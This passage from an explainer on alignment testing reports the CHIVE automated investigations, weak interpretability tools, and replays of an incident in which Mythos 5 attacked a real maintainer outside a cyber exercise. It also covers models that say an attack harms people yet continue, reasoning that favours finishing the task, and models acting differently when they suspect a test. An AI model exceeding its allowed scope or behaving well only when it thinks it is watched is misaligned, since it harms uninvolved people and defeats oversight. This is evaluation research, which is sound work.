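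The principles are hard to satisfy together. Gerson and Aditya say that current models seldom misbehave consistently without some contrivance. One of their methods is to start with all five principles in mind and revise the scenario until the behaviour appears, which risks circular analysis. The other is to start with a scenario that already produces the behaviour and remove its flaws one at a time. This has a similar risk if the original scenario was tuned, because the behaviour may fade whichever flaw the researcher removes.

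### Thousands of investigations by an AI system

Writing and testing these edits by hand takes a long time. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the process with a system called CHIVE, which works in four steps:

1. It gives a set of prompts to the model under study and collects 30 responses to each.
2. A second model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
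3. An investigating agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much the frequency of the behaviour changes.
4. A separate judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma model made a coding error in a function that produces random numbers. The investigator proposed that the names of the function's inputs had misled the model. The investigator could test this by renaming the inputs, which should prevent the error if the explanation is right.

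Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured result of each edit rather than the written explanations, because a language model wrote the explanations and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. With 30 responses to each version, the margin of error on a difference can reach 25 percentage points, so the experiments detect large effects better than small ones.

The researchers then used these results to test interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some tests, it could also make five calls to one of three tools:

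- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which turns activations into a written description
- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features.

None of the tools improved on predictions from the transcript alone. This held for two studied models and three families of predicting models, and it did not change after attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better.

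The tools were sometimes useful. In the Gemma case, one of them indicated that the model was probably generating a whole number between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the misleading names. In other cases they left out the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their output usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

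Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be easier to detect in a model's activations. Developers also use these tools to find out what a model believed when it acted. But the researchers point out that such findings often imply a prediction about how the model would act if the scenario were edited. For example, saying that a model thought it had permission to bypass a restriction is reassuring only if the model would have stopped without that belief. They recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

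Training on CHIVE's results can also teach models to predict how edits to a scenario would change their own behavior. After this training, two Qwen models were much better at predicting whether removing a hint from a question would change their answer, even though the training data contained no examples with hints.

### Replaying the July 2026 incident

Researchers can also edit a real case after it has happened. In July 2026, AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had internet access and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to compromise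 a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

The model had described the people it targeted as "personas", which suggested that it had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. If so, telling the model that the person was real should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident. During long tasks, the software periodically replaces the record of the agent's work with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and changed misleading words such as "persona" to neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information saying or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated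 to the exercise and that the internet connection was real. Another model simulated the results of the agent's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

The added information made no difference to the attack rate. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 edits, so its true rate under those conditions is probably at least 86%. When a section explicitly telling it not to attack was added, it continued in three of 25 runs.

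The researchers also asked the model directly about the situation. After about four edits, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but the edits had not changed its behavior. This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that the model attacked only because nobody had told it the maintainer was real.

It is weaker evidence that the model knowingly harmed someone. A direct question makes the model consider the maintainer, which it might not do while working on the task. When AISI tested several models in this replay, each one explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked. In the runs with all 16 edits, the longer Mythos 5 worked, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. Its answer before resuming the task may therefore differ from the one it would have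 given when it acted.

The results also depend on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack despite saying, when asked, that it would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

### Whether the reasoning was biased towards finishing the task

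Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion it needed to finish its task influenced how it read the evidence. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not human, though many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, and all of them favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated.

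That one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real, so an argument that the maintainer was simulated was likely to be bad whatever the model's motive. The comparison between models is better evidence, because some less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors.

The researchers could test this idea more directly with an edit that makes the attack less useful, by adding an easy, permitted way to complete the exercise while leaving the evidence about the maintainer unchanged. If the model's reasoning were merely poor, it should still conclude that the maintainer was simulated, but it should reach that conclusion less often if the task were influencing its reasoning.

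In September 2026, Anthropic published a similar study of four cases in which its models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, and it shows that the reason can differ between models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed parts of this run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its mistaken belief that it had permission therefore explains much of what it did.

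In another of those cases, Mythos 5 did not meaningfully change its actions when it was made clearer that the environment was real, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, so what a model says it believes can depend on who it thinks will see the answer.

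Anthropic first reported that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said.

### When the model suspects a test

An edit to a scenario may also change whether the model thinks it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues distinguish two kinds of suspicion, which can bias results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse than it would in real life, because it expects no one to be harmed, while one that thinks someone is testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) may behave better.

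Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves in 10% of the runs where it doesn't. Without a threat, it suspects a test in 20% of runs, so its overall misbehavior rate is 8%. Adding a threat raises the rate in unsuspecting runs to 13%, but also makes the model suspicious in 40% of runs. The overall rate is then 0.6 × 13%, or 7.8%. The threat appears to have no effect, although it makes the model noticeably more likely to misbehave when it doesn't suspect a test.

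Edits do affect whether models suspect they are being tested. In the propensity study, Järviniemi and colleagues used the same statistical model to analyse how often the Claude 4.5 models mentioned being tested. Goal conflicts and threats changed the odds of a mention by a factor of two at most. Whether people would review the agent's actions, and whether those actions would work, had effects of similar size, though these factors influenced behaviour much less. The researchers found these results surprising and harder to predict than the effects on behaviour.

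Discarding every run in which the model mentions being tested would not solve the problem. A model can suspect a test without saying so, and the remaining runs may differ in other ways from those removed.

The difficulty is clearest in comparisons between older and newer models. After replaying the incident, AISI tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. The table shows how often each model attempted the final stage of an attack on someone outside the exercise, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

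| Model | Attempted the attack | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

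Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if attacking were easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs reached the limit on how much text it could process before the exercise ended.

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to recognise that the exercise was a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Anthropic's September assessment gives some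 support to the training explanation. It found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, but this does not show how much of the fall in attacks came from training.

In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. AISI still recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated. Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated, and OpenAI has found statements of this kind in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. The attacks were also outside GPT-6 Astra's assigned task, whether or not the targets were real.

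Developers can also look inside the model for signs that it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. A reviewing model with interpretability tools judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Another reason for caution is that the 43% is a claim about what caused the model's choices, and tools that read activations did not help to predict causes in the CHIVE study.

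Editing the signs that a scenario is a test would provide more direct evidence. The propensity study did this on a small scale. Many published alignment tests tell the model to put its reasoning inside a tag called "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING", and some researchers suspected that models had learned to act differently when they saw it. Using the tag affected the most capable group of models only slightly.

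A tester could vary the signs of a test along with the edit of interest. To study a threat, for example, the tester would run four versions of the scenario, with and without the threat and with and without obvious signs of a test. If the threat has the same effect on the odds of the action whether or not the signs are present, the model's suspicion that it is being tested is less likely to explain that effect. If the effect appears only when the signs are obvious, the experiment has probably measured how the model behaves in tests that involve threats.
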